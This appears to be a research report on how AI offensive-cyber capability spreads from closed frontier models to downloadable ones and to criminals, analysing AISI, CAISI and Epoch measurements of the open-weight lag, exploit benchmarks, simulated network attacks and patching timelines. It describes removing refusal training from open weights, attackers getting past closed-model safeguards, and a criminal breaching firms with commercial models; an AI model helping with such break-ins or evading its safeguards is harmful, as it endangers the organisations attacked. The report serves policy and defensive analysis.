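# How AI hacking tools spread from frontier models to criminals

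## What does it mean for AI hacking ability to spread to criminals?

Almost all software contains mistakes, and some of them let outsiders do things the owner never allowed. Security researchers, criminals and spies all look for these flaws, the researchers to fix them and the others to break in. Finding them used to be slow work for skilled people, but large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can now do much of the work. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, dates the first discovery of an unknown flaw by an AI model to 2024. Through most of 2025, models found such flaws in ones and tens. In February 2026, one model, Claude Opus 4.6 from the US company Anthropic, found more than 500, and in April Anthropic said its next model had found thousands.

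A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, and the companies that build the models best at hacking restrict their use. Hacking ability spreads to criminals when people who break into computers for money get a model good enough for their purposes, either by misusing a restricted one or by downloading a free one. They also have to get results with it, since many people could have such a model on their laptop and never manage a break-in.

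### Models, safeguards and harnesses

A model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps that file private, and users send requests to the developer's service. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains how releasing a model's weights weakens safeguards against misuse. The developer of a closed model can monitor its use, filter requests, ban accounts, fix faulty safeguards and withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, the developer permanently loses these options. Theремaining safeguard is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can often undo it easily. When AISI tested two recent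 open-weight models, their safeguards barely hindered the testing. Open weights also have benefits, since a firm can run the model on its own machines without sending data to anyone, and no provider can change it or switch it off.

Criminals can misuse closed models as well. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sophisticated attackers in tests got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten tries. Hacking requests are also hard to filter, because a security tester hired by a company asks for much the same things as a criminal, and a filter can't detect the user's intent. The security columnist Uren (2026) points out in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that only intent separates the two.

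Hacking takes many steps, so the models that matter here work as agents. An agent carries out a task by using tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, and responding to the results. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (Koch, 2026) distinguishes agents from chatbots by their use of tools, their planning with a memory of earlier attempts, and their ability to act on real systems. The harness is the software that supplies the tools and memory and organises the work. According to IAPS, performance depends on the system around the model as well as the model itself, and weaker models inside purpose-built systems have outperformed stronger ones. Someone who cannot get the best model can therefore make up part of the difference by building a better harness.

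### From a flaw to a break-in

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes discovery, which is finding a weakness in code, from exploit development, which is working out the input or code (the exploit) that turns the weakness to the attacker's advantage. An attacker needs both, and some real flaws are nearly useless. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library that much of the internet relies on. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) judged that it would be hard to turn this flaw into a working exploit.

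The recent jump came mostly in exploit-writing. Carlini and colleagues tested two generations of model on the same flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a program overnight and had a complete exploit the next morning. These results show what the model can do, but they are only indirect evidence about crime because criminals did not have access to it. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence two months later and agreed about exploit-writing, but was less sure that there had been a jump in finding flaws. Earlier models were already good at that, and the surge in discoveries may be due largely to the money that Anthropic and others had just spent on the search.

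The risk from a flaw also depends on who knows about it. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about or hasn't fixed, so the owners of affected machines have nothing to install. An N-day already has a published fix, but machines without it are still vulnerable. N-days are usually easier to exploit, because attackers can learn from the announcement where to look.

An attacker with a working exploit must still find machines that have the flaw, deliver the exploit, and move from one computer to the next to reach something worth stealing or locking. Researchers test whether models can do this on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. One of AISI's ranges imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines, and the attack takes 32 steps, or roughly 20 hours of work for a human expert. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, IAPS notes, while Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the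 first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a larger advance in these long simulations than on single puzzles, where progress was steadier. The ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-run company should be much harder to break into.

### How the criminal trade works

Few criminals do all of this themselves. *Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (IOCTA) 2026* (2026), from the EU police agency Europol, describes a market of specialists. Some run infostealers, malicious programs that collect passwords from infected computers. Initial access brokers sell access to companies' systems. Ransomware locks or steals a victim's data and holds it for payment. Its developers rent it to "affiliates" who carry out the attacks, and can also provide help with the negotiations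 and a site for leaking stolen files. Other specialists launder the cryptocurrency or rent out servers whose operators ignore the police. Qilin, a dominant ransomware operation in 2025, let its affiliates keep 80 to 85% of each ransom. Europol counted more than 120 active ransomware brands that year.

In a market like this, a new technique needs only one capable seller to spread. Koch expects "capability packaging": most criminals will never discover a flaw in an operating system, but they may well rent a service with the AI already built in. The exceptions at the top include closed groups that, according to Europol, write their own malware and carry out their own attacks, among them Cl0p, which has a long record of using zero-days. A frontier model's skill at exploits would directly help a group like that.

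The spread of AI hacking ability matters much less for most criminals, judging by how break-ins start. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from roughly the year to autumn 2025. Attackers got in through exploited flaws in 31% of them, phishing messages in 16%, abuse of passwords and other credentials in 13%, and pretexting, where the attacker persuades someone with an invented story, in 6%. Exploited flaws had just overtaken credentials as the most common route. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) attributes this to organisations that are slow to install fixes, and notes that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted flaw-hunting. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026), which should be read with some caution because it comes from a security vendor, likewise traces most successful intrusions to exposed services,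 weak identity controls and unpatched equipment.

Criminals may need AI with hacking ability well below the frontier. Verizon found that when criminals used AI to write malware, the result mostly repeated well-known techniques. In the median case, 55 existing malicious programs already did the same job, and under 2.5% of the observations involved rare techniques.

Uren describes a lone attacker who got into at least 14 companies with the help of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The attacker was so careless that he edited his CV on the hacked machine he was working from. Neither model was still at the frontier when the case came to light in June 2026. Uren thinks a free model running on the attacker's own computer could now do the same, though he also says that open-weight models still can't run fully automated campaigns and that experts gain the most from them. His claim about the free model is an untested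 judgement. The case is also a small and unrepresentative sample, because careful attackers don't leave their files where researchers can read them.

### Three delays

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to offer it to the public, which raised the public question of how long restricted abilities stay restricted. It gave access to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* that the purpose was to give defenders "a head start". Exploits were a main reason for the caution. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they were most concerned by the model's ability to combine its findings into complete attacks. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests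 for such dangers, expected other companies to release similar models in six to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*. He added that Anthropic had never formally planned a general release of this version. Nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic itself released Fable 5, a public model of the same class with safeguards against hacking, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

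Graham's estimate of six to 18 months applies to rival companies, whose models might be just as closed as Anthropic's. It doesn't cover how soon anyone can download such a model, or how soon criminals will regularly use one. Three terms distinguish these developments.

The **release lag** is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that performs about as well. AISI most recently measured it at four to seven months. The **adoption lag** is the time between a capability becoming available and criminals using it routinely. Its length depends on whether somebody builds a usable harness and whether the new method pays better than buying a stolen password.

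**Remediation time** is the time from the day a flaw becomes known to the day most affected systems have the fix. Verizon looked at flaws on a US government list of those that attackers already use. Organisations had fully fixed only 26% of them, and the median time to a full fix had risen from 32 days to 43. That median presumably leaves out the many flaws that were never fully fixed.

An imagined case shows how the time periods fit together. Suppose AI can turn a newly published fix for an office firewall into a working exploit overnight, with no expert involved. The six months below fall within AISI's range and the 43 days are Verizon's median, but the five months are invented.

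| Date | Event | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | A developer releases a closed-weight model with the capability | Release lag starts |
| 1 August 2027 | Another developer releases an open-weight model about as good | Release lag ends after six months; adoption lag starts |
| October 2027 | A skilled criminal gets it working in a harness and rents it to ransomware affiliates | Adoption lag continues |
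| 1 January 2028 | Affiliates use it as a matter of routine | Adoption lag ends after five months |
| 10 January 2028 | The firewall's maker announces a flaw and publishes the fix | Remediation time starts |
| 12 January 2028 | Affiliates have an exploit and start breaking in | Remediation time continues |
| 22 February 2028 | Most of the firewalls have the fix | Remediation time ends after 43 days |

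The damage occurs in the 41 days between 12 January and 22 February. A longer release lag would delay the first such episode without shortening it, and the next flaw in the firewall would start another. Faster patching would shorten every episode. Two days from fix to exploit may even be an overestimate. IAPS cites a tally in which the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. The tally covers only flaws that someone exploited, so it is weak evidence about a flaw picked at random.

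The table also simplifies the timeline. Criminals who get past the closed model's safeguards can start in February 2027, before anything is free to download. In that case, the adoption lag overlaps with the release lag.

What a head start can do about any of this depends on how quickly defenders act. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models the problem with three times. *T_P* is when the chosen defenders finish putting their protection in place. *T_S* is when a capable adversary gets an adequate substitute by any route, such as theft, access through a middleman or a rival's open release. The third, *τ*, is when the developer releases the model to everyone. An exclusive head start then requires

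*T_P* < min{*T_S*, *τ*},

which means that the protection must be working before the adversary's substitute or the public release, whichever comes sooner. Merely having the model early counts for nothing. Commey also allows a separate delay between the release of weights and anyone's effective use of them, which is roughly the adoption lag of a single actor.

Suppose the flaw was in the firewall in February 2027, and the maker used its early access to the closed model to find it and published a fix on 15 March. Forty-three days later is 27 April, three months before the open-weight model is released, and the condition holds for owners who installed the fix by then. Owners who never install it are worse off than before, because the flaw is now public and from August anyone can download a model that can exploit it.

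This raises the questions of how long these delays last for the abilities criminals would actually use, and what developers, governments and the owners of vulnerable systems can do in that time.

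## How far behind the frontier are downloadable models at hacking?

AISI's measurements put the best downloadable models roughly four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. Its newest result, from December 2026, fits a lag of just under five months. These estimates come from only a few models and tests, and they measure only time. The lag can shrink while the gap in ability stays just as large.

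### Matching an open model to an older closed one

AISI gives the same hacking tasks to an open-weight model and a series of earlier closed models. It then finds the closed model that did about as well and counts the months between the two release dates.

For its July 2026 study, AISI picked two Chinese models that were candidates for the lead among open-weight models when they came out: GLM-5.2 from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and V4-Pro from DeepSeek. It compared them with closed models on 70 narrow tasks, each of which exercises a particular skill, such as attacking a website or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI sorts the tasks by the kind of person who could do them:

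| Level | Typical person | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | One to three years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | Three to ten years | 19 |
| Expert | More than ten years | 8 |

Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, so the cap limits how long it can work on a problem. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well at all four levels as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

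AISI also ran both open models on The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, where they did worse. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, almost seven months its senior. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was behind the frontier even at release.

"Four to seven months" combines two estimates of GLM-5.2's lag, four months on the narrow tasks and seven on the ranges, rather than giving a margin of error around one estimate. The figure describes only the best open model of the moment, and V4-Pro lagged by more than seven months on the ranges.

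AISI trusts the narrow-task results more because it has many narrow tasks and only a few ranges. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls on a range lacks the skill for the next step or has lost track of a long job. But a break-in is a long job, so the range result is more relevant to crime, though less reliable.

The lag also grows between releases of strong open models. The frontier model that GLM-5.2 matched was four months old when GLM-5.2 came out and five months old by mid-July, when the next strong open model appeared. On an average day, the lag is therefore some weeks longer than AISI's figure.

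AISI compares the result with a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. That earlier figure comes from internal tests that AISI has not published in detail, but some results from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) provide a rough check. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, on two older sets of hacking tasks, CVE-Bench and Cybench. It scored 50.5% on CVE-Bench and 40.0% on Cybench, compared with 66.7% and 46.9% for Opus 4, a closed model that Anthropic released in May. Moonshot's model was behind a model almost six months older, which is consistent with AISI's figure.

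In the same results, the size of the lag also depends heavily on the test. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, released in August 2025, scored 49.5% on Cybench, ahead of Opus 4, but 42.2% on CVE-Bench, far behind it. Its lag was under three months on Cybench and clearly longer on CVE-Bench.

### CAISI's scale

CAISI gets around this problem by pooling several tests into one ability score for each model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In the simplest version of the method, a model of ability *a* solves a task of difficulty *d* with probability

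*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*d* − *a*)/400)).

Chess ratings use the same formula. An extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model with a 50% chance at a task has odds of 1 to 1, and 400 more points would raise them to 10 to 1, or a 91% chance. The same 400 points would raise a 10% chance to 53%, but a 90% chance only to 99%. Two models with very different abilities can therefore get nearly the same score on a test that is easy for both, so an old benchmark can make an open model look closer to the frontier than it is.

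On this scale, CAISI found GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6 at hacking, a lag of four months, which is consistent with AISI's narrow tasks. In general ability, measured across hacking, software, science and mathematics, it was level with GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on a private software test, which CAISI wrote so that no developer could have trained on the answers. Its developer, Z.ai, had placed its coding ability higher, roughly between the newer Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

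The pooled score hides differences between skills. On CTF-Archive, a collection of hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 70.5%, Mythos Preview 65.6% and GLM-5.2 39.3%. On ExploitBench, a test of exploit-writing, Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, GPT-5.5 40.7% and GLM-5.2 21.4%. The open model, GLM-5.2, came last on both tests, 31.2 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on the first and 35.8 behind Mythos Preview on the second.

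### Kimi K3: a few months behind and far below

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, with the weights to follow by the 27th. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test published a week after the release, found the model significantly below the frontier.

Part of the evidence was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the fix for the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can, much like a criminal who has just seen a software maker publish a patch. The score is the share of 16 milestones the model reaches, from running the faulty code to arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can make the target run any code.

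Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. CAISI's own report two weeks earlier had GLM-5.2 at 21.4%, so a difference of two or three points means little. The top US models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Kimi K3 didn't achieve code execution on any of the 41 flaws, but it could still reach 32% because partial progress earns points. The top US models achieved code execution on an average of 20 flaws.

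On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded from the one success that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it access to the network.

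The joint assessment gives no lag in months and doesn't name the US models in its averages, but AISI's earlier results on the same range allow an estimate. Opus 4.6, from February, averaged 16 steps, and the first version of Mythos Preview, from April, averaged 22. Kimi K3 in July was a little above Opus 4.6 and well below Mythos Preview, which puts it about five months behind. That lag is consistent with being "significantly below the frontier" because the frontier moved a long way in those five months.

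Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reached a similar view after testing a copy of Kimi K3 that it ran itself. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of multi-stage attacks. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that closed models began to solve some of them in early 2026, and that Kimi K3 was the first open model to do so. Kimi K3 is still well behind Mythos 5, which by June was completing 36.7% of its runs on the same test, according to figures that Epoch AI collected. Kimi K3 also solved nothing in Irregular's harder suite of open-ended research on real software. Irregular thinks the model is limited more by its unreliability over long operations than by gaps in its knowledge of hacking.

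### GLM-5.3 and the exploit gap

Open models had been weakest at writing exploits, and a month later Z.ai reported a large improvement. Its GLM-5.3, launched in mid-August, scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double its predecessor's score, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). CAISI had measured Mythos Preview at 57.2%. The two scores are not quite comparable, since CAISI ran its own version of the test and Z.ai evaluated its own model. If they were, an open model would have come within three points of Mythos Preview in a little over four months.

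Other testers have confirmed at least the direction. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good at exploit development as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete exploits unaided. They add that on 17 September CAISI had ranked it first among open-weight models for hacking. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for restricting such models, so its opinion alone would be weak evidence.

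Z.ai's other headline result deserves less weight. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test called CyberGym, just above Mythos 5's 83.8%. Epoch AI suspects that models are already scoring about as high as CyberGym's flawed questions allow. If so, the test can't show which of two good models is better.

GLM-5.3 made progress on longer attacks but did not catch up with the frontier. It completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). "At least once" is a lenient standard, because a scenario would count as completed even if the model failed nine times and succeeded on the tenth.

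A broader measure gives a longer lag. Epoch AI combines many hacking benchmarks into a single index. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry finds that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on the index, matches the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. This lag is at the upper end of AISI's range. Developers can make fast progress on exploit-writing by working on it, while the average over all hacking skills improves more slowly.

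### The December measurement

AISI published its latest comparison, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, on 8 December 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open model that Moonshot made by training Kimi K3 further, and Claude Mythos 5 is a closed model that AISI chose to represent the frontier of June 2026. AISI reports that the two did about equally well on three new ranges with stronger security than its earlier ones, and that the lag has "broadly held".

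Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised the weights for 4 November, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. The lag is therefore four and a half months for use through Moonshot's service and just under five months for download. The download date is the relevant one for criminals who want a model that nobody can monitor or withdraw.

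*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes the ranges. The first, Doing Life, is a small company network with up-to-date antivirus on every machine and weaker login methods disabled. The model starts inside the network and has 23 steps to complete. Kimi K3.1 Pro finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 20 steps, while Mythos 5 finished in two of ten and averaged 19. In a harder version, the model starts outside with no passwords, and its only way in is a vulnerable website that AISI has deliberately exposed. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed that attack once in ten attempts, while Mythos 5 never got past step 21. Each success cost about $42 in fees.

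The hardest range, Zero Energy, has no planted attack route, and a security review found no way in. Each of the two models made 12 attempts and failed every time. A week earlier, however, AISI had announced that two newer closed models from OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into it in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that the models found attack paths that nobody had planted.

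In July, AISI warned that its figures could not show whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. The December results show that one open model has now done so on network attacks, after the usual lag. The new ranges did not test exploit-writing, so they do not show whether Kimi K3.1 Pro can finish the browser exploits that Kimi K3 could not.

| Open-weight model | Closed model or level it matched | Test | Lag in months |
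|---|---|---|---|
| Open models of January to September 2025 | Not published | AISI, internal tests | 6–10 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | AISI, narrow tasks | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | AISI, narrow tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | AISI, The Last Ones | Just under 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | CAISI, pooled score | 4 |
| Kimi K3 | Slightly above Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones (lag estimated from the step counts) | About 5 |
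| GLM-5.3 | Closed frontier of 6–7 months earlier | Epoch AI, index of benchmarks | 6–7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 | AISI, three new ranges | 4.5–5 |

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's closed frontier during 2027 (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). The table implies roughly the same timing. Both Astra models existed by the start of December, so a lag of up to seven months would bring an open model that can beat Zero Energy by July 2027. The forecast assumes that the pattern of 2026 continues, but one year with a handful of matched models is weak evidence of a pattern.

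### What ten attempts can settle

Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded three times on Doing Life and Mythos 5 succeeded twice. This is only weak evidence that the two models are equal, and no evidence that Kimi, the open model, is better.

If a model has the same chance of completing the range on every attempt, three successes in ten give a standard 95% confidence interval for that chance of about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, three or more successes would occur in about one in 40 sets of ten attempts, and if it were 65%, three or fewer would be about equally rare. For Mythos 5's two successes, the interval is about 3% to 56%. These results are consistent with almost any difference in ability between the two models. Even if one model succeeded half the time and the other a fifth of the time, the weaker one would match or beat the stronger one over ten attempts each about once in nine comparisons.

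The average number of steps is better evidence because it also counts progress made in failed attempts. Averages of 20 and 19 out of 23 suggest that the models are similar, but one could still get past a hard step near the end more often than the other. Faisal reports that AISI accepts it can't rule out modest differences.

The failures on Zero Energy need the same caution, because no successes in 12 attempts is compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%. A gang with a long list of targets could make money at a much lower rate. AISI concluded that neither model can break into a well-secured network with no known weaknesses. The stronger evidence for this is that neither model put together a complete attack chain in any of the attempts.

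Some of the differences are far too large to be luck. Kimi K3 scored 0 out of 41 on code execution, which would be very unlikely if its true success rate were above 9%, while the best closed models scored 49%. So those models did lead at writing exploits in July, at least for flaws in V8, a single, unusually well-protected program.

### Why a shorter lag need not mean a smaller gap

The open models' lag of four to seven months is shorter than the lag of six to ten. Whether they have also come closer in ability depends on how fast the frontier was improving, because the gap in ability is whatever the frontier gained during the lag.

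AISI measures that speed with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes at 80% reliability. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, a figure also given in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI revised the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026.

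If the horizon doubles every *D* months, a model that is *L* months behind has a horizon that is shorter by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*). The two lags and the two doubling times give four results:

| | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Lag of 6 to 10 months | 1.7 to 2.4 | 2.4 to 4.4 |
| Lag of 4 to 7 months | 1.4 to 1.8 | 1.8 to 2.8 |

A first estimate of the gap combines each lag with AISI's estimate of the doubling time at that point. By this estimate, the best closed model could reliably do tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as the best open model could in 2025, and 1.8 to 2.8 times as long in 2026. The open models came no closer, even though the lag fell by about a third. When the best closed model could reliably do one-hour tasks, the best open one could do tasks of 25 to 36 minutes on the 2025 figures and 21 to 33 minutes on the 2026 figures.

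This pairing is flawed because AISI's figure of 4.7 months covers the whole period since late 2024, not just 2026, so it also replaces the eight-month estimate for most of 2025. Using 4.7 months throughout means comparing the two entries in the right-hand column, where the gap does shrink, from a factor of 2.4–4.4 to a factor of 1.8–2.8.

But the doubling time was probably shorter than 4.7 months between February and June 2026. GLM-5.2 came out in June and matched models from February, so it trailed the frontier by whatever closed models had gained in between. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both came out in that period and were well above AISI's trend. If the doubling time were three months, for example, a lag of four to seven months would mean a factor of 2.5 to 5, slightly more than the highest estimate for 2025.

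Epoch AI's index allows another rough estimate of the same gap. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in April 2026, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. If Opus 4.6 was on that trend in February, Mythos Preview was about nine months of ordinary progress ahead of it, despite coming only two months later. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 four months after it came out, so GLM-5.2 was also about nine months of progress behind Mythos Preview, or anywhere from five to fifteen given the interval. On this evidence, the gap in ability probably did not narrow in the first half of 2026, although the lag in months shrank.

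These calculations have the same weaknesses as the time horizons they are based on. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of them, so the test can no longer measure those models' limits. AISI also caps models at 2.5 million tokens per task, because without the cap they succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. However, the estimated doubling time doesn't depend much on any one model. It stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when each model is left out in turn.

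Independent estimates are similar. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks in general, using data from METR, a research non-profit. Lyptus Research, which worked with ten professional security experts, found that AI's offensive cyber capabilities have doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. With a doubling time of 5.7 months, downloadable models would now be behind the frontier by a factor of 1.6 to 2.3.

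A model that can do tasks twice as long is not twice as dangerous, either. If a crime takes 20 minutes of expert work, an open model with a 25-minute horizon is already good enough for it, and the gap to the frontier makes no difference.

### Do the tests underrate open models?

Some people who use open-weight models for security work think official tests understate what the models can do. They say Kimi K3 uses so many tokens that it may reach AISI's limit while it is still making progress. The limit also counts text that the model rereads, so 100 million tokens is less than it sounds. GLM-5.2 gets worse as the text it is working with grows longer, so a harness designed to work around that weakness could get more out of it than a general one. These users place both models closer to the frontier than AISI does, mostly based on their own experience.

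AISI concedes part of this, writing in July that its set-up "likely slightly underestimates" what open models can do because it had not tuned anything to suit them. Even a slight underestimate can add months to the measured lag. Suppose the tests captured only three quarters of an open model's true time horizon but all of a closed model's. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, the measured lag would be about two months too long, so a true lag of four months would appear as six.

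The complaint about token limits is weaker for the narrow tasks. AISI repeated that comparison with 20 times the token limit and its full set of 96 tasks, and the downloadable models matched the same closed models as before. More tokens also help closed models. AISI found that performance on its ranges was still rising at 100 million tokens, and that recent models gained the most from a higher limit. In December it allowed 200 million tokens per attempt.

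The complaint is stronger for the ranges, because AISI doesn't know why GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11. If the model struggled to manage a long job, a better harness might have taken it further, and criminals could build one. But Irregular's results limit how much of the gap a better set-up could explain. Irregular ran its own copy of Kimi K3 on different tests and still found the closed models clearly ahead.

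CAISI guards against unfair testing differently. It downloads the open models and runs them on its own servers. For GLM-5.2, it used a compressed version because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its customers, and it checked its set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. This rules out gross errors, but it doesn't show what the model could do after someone had spent a month adapting it.

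However, closed models get an advantage in these tests that few criminals would have. To measure full ability, the testers switch off closed models' outer safeguards, such as the filters that block hacking requests. AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offers it, and it refused nothing. For a criminal who has to get past Anthropic's filters to use Mythos 5 but can use Kimi K3.1 Pro without that obstacle, the lag may already be zero.

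### Easier than a real company

Like The Last Ones, the new ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Both versions of Doing Life contain a route that AISI deliberately included, and the simulated companies keep everything on their own premises, whereas many real companies rely on cloud services. AISI has made the newer ranges harder with antivirus and better settings, but Martin reports that AISI does not claim that a model that succeeds on them could break into a well-defended network.

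These omissions probably affect the absolute results more than the lag, since open and closed models face the same undefended network. They could also distort the lag if closed models are better at avoiding detection or at recovering after a defender has removed them from the network. No published AISI comparison of open and closed models has measured those skills. Irregular's view that open models are weakest at sustaining a long operation suggests that active defenders would hinder them more than closed models. If so, the lag is longer than five months against a company with a working security team, and about what AISI measured against a small firm with nobody watching.

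## How does frontier hacking ability reach cheaper models?

A downloadable model gets better at hacking when its developer makes it a better programmer, trains it on security work, or trains it on a stronger model's answers. Its users can also improve its results with a good harness, and a low price lets them make more attempts. Of these, only training on a stronger model's answers requires access to that model.

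### A by-product of better programming

To find security flaws, a model has to read a program and work out how the program will handle input its author never expected. Programmers do much the same when they debug. Breaking into a network also takes planning and recovering from mistakes, as any long task does. So a company that only wants a better coding assistant will probably end up with a model that is also better at hacking.

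In June 2025, Anthropic reported that models with no special training in security could carry out multi-stage attacks on networks of dozens of machines with a suitable toolkit. Kimi K3.1 Pro may be a more striking example. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the weights and says that this reduced the model's hacking skills. AISI still found that the model performed as well as Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks. Either general training was enough to produce the skills, or the cut was too small to matter. Only testing the model with and without the cut could show which explanation is right.

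General progress doesn't improve every hacking skill equally, though. Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks, but UK AISI and CAISI found that it did much worse at writing browser exploits.

### Training for security work

Developers train a model in two stages. Pretraining produces a base model by teaching it to predict text from an enormous collection. Post-training teaches it to carry out tasks, often by having it attempt them many times while software checks the results and reinforces what worked. Hacking suits this method because software can easily check whether the model got into the test system.

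GLM-5.3 shows how much post-training can improve a model. In *GLM-5.3*, the model's documentation, Z.ai states that it has the same base model as GLM-5.2, released about two months earlier, and that every gain came from post-training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise security tasks in controlled environments to make it better at finding flaws. But Z.ai describes the hacking ability as "emergent" and writes that it grew faster than expected as post-training expanded. The practice and the broader training in coding probably both contributed, but Z.ai hasn't separated their effects.

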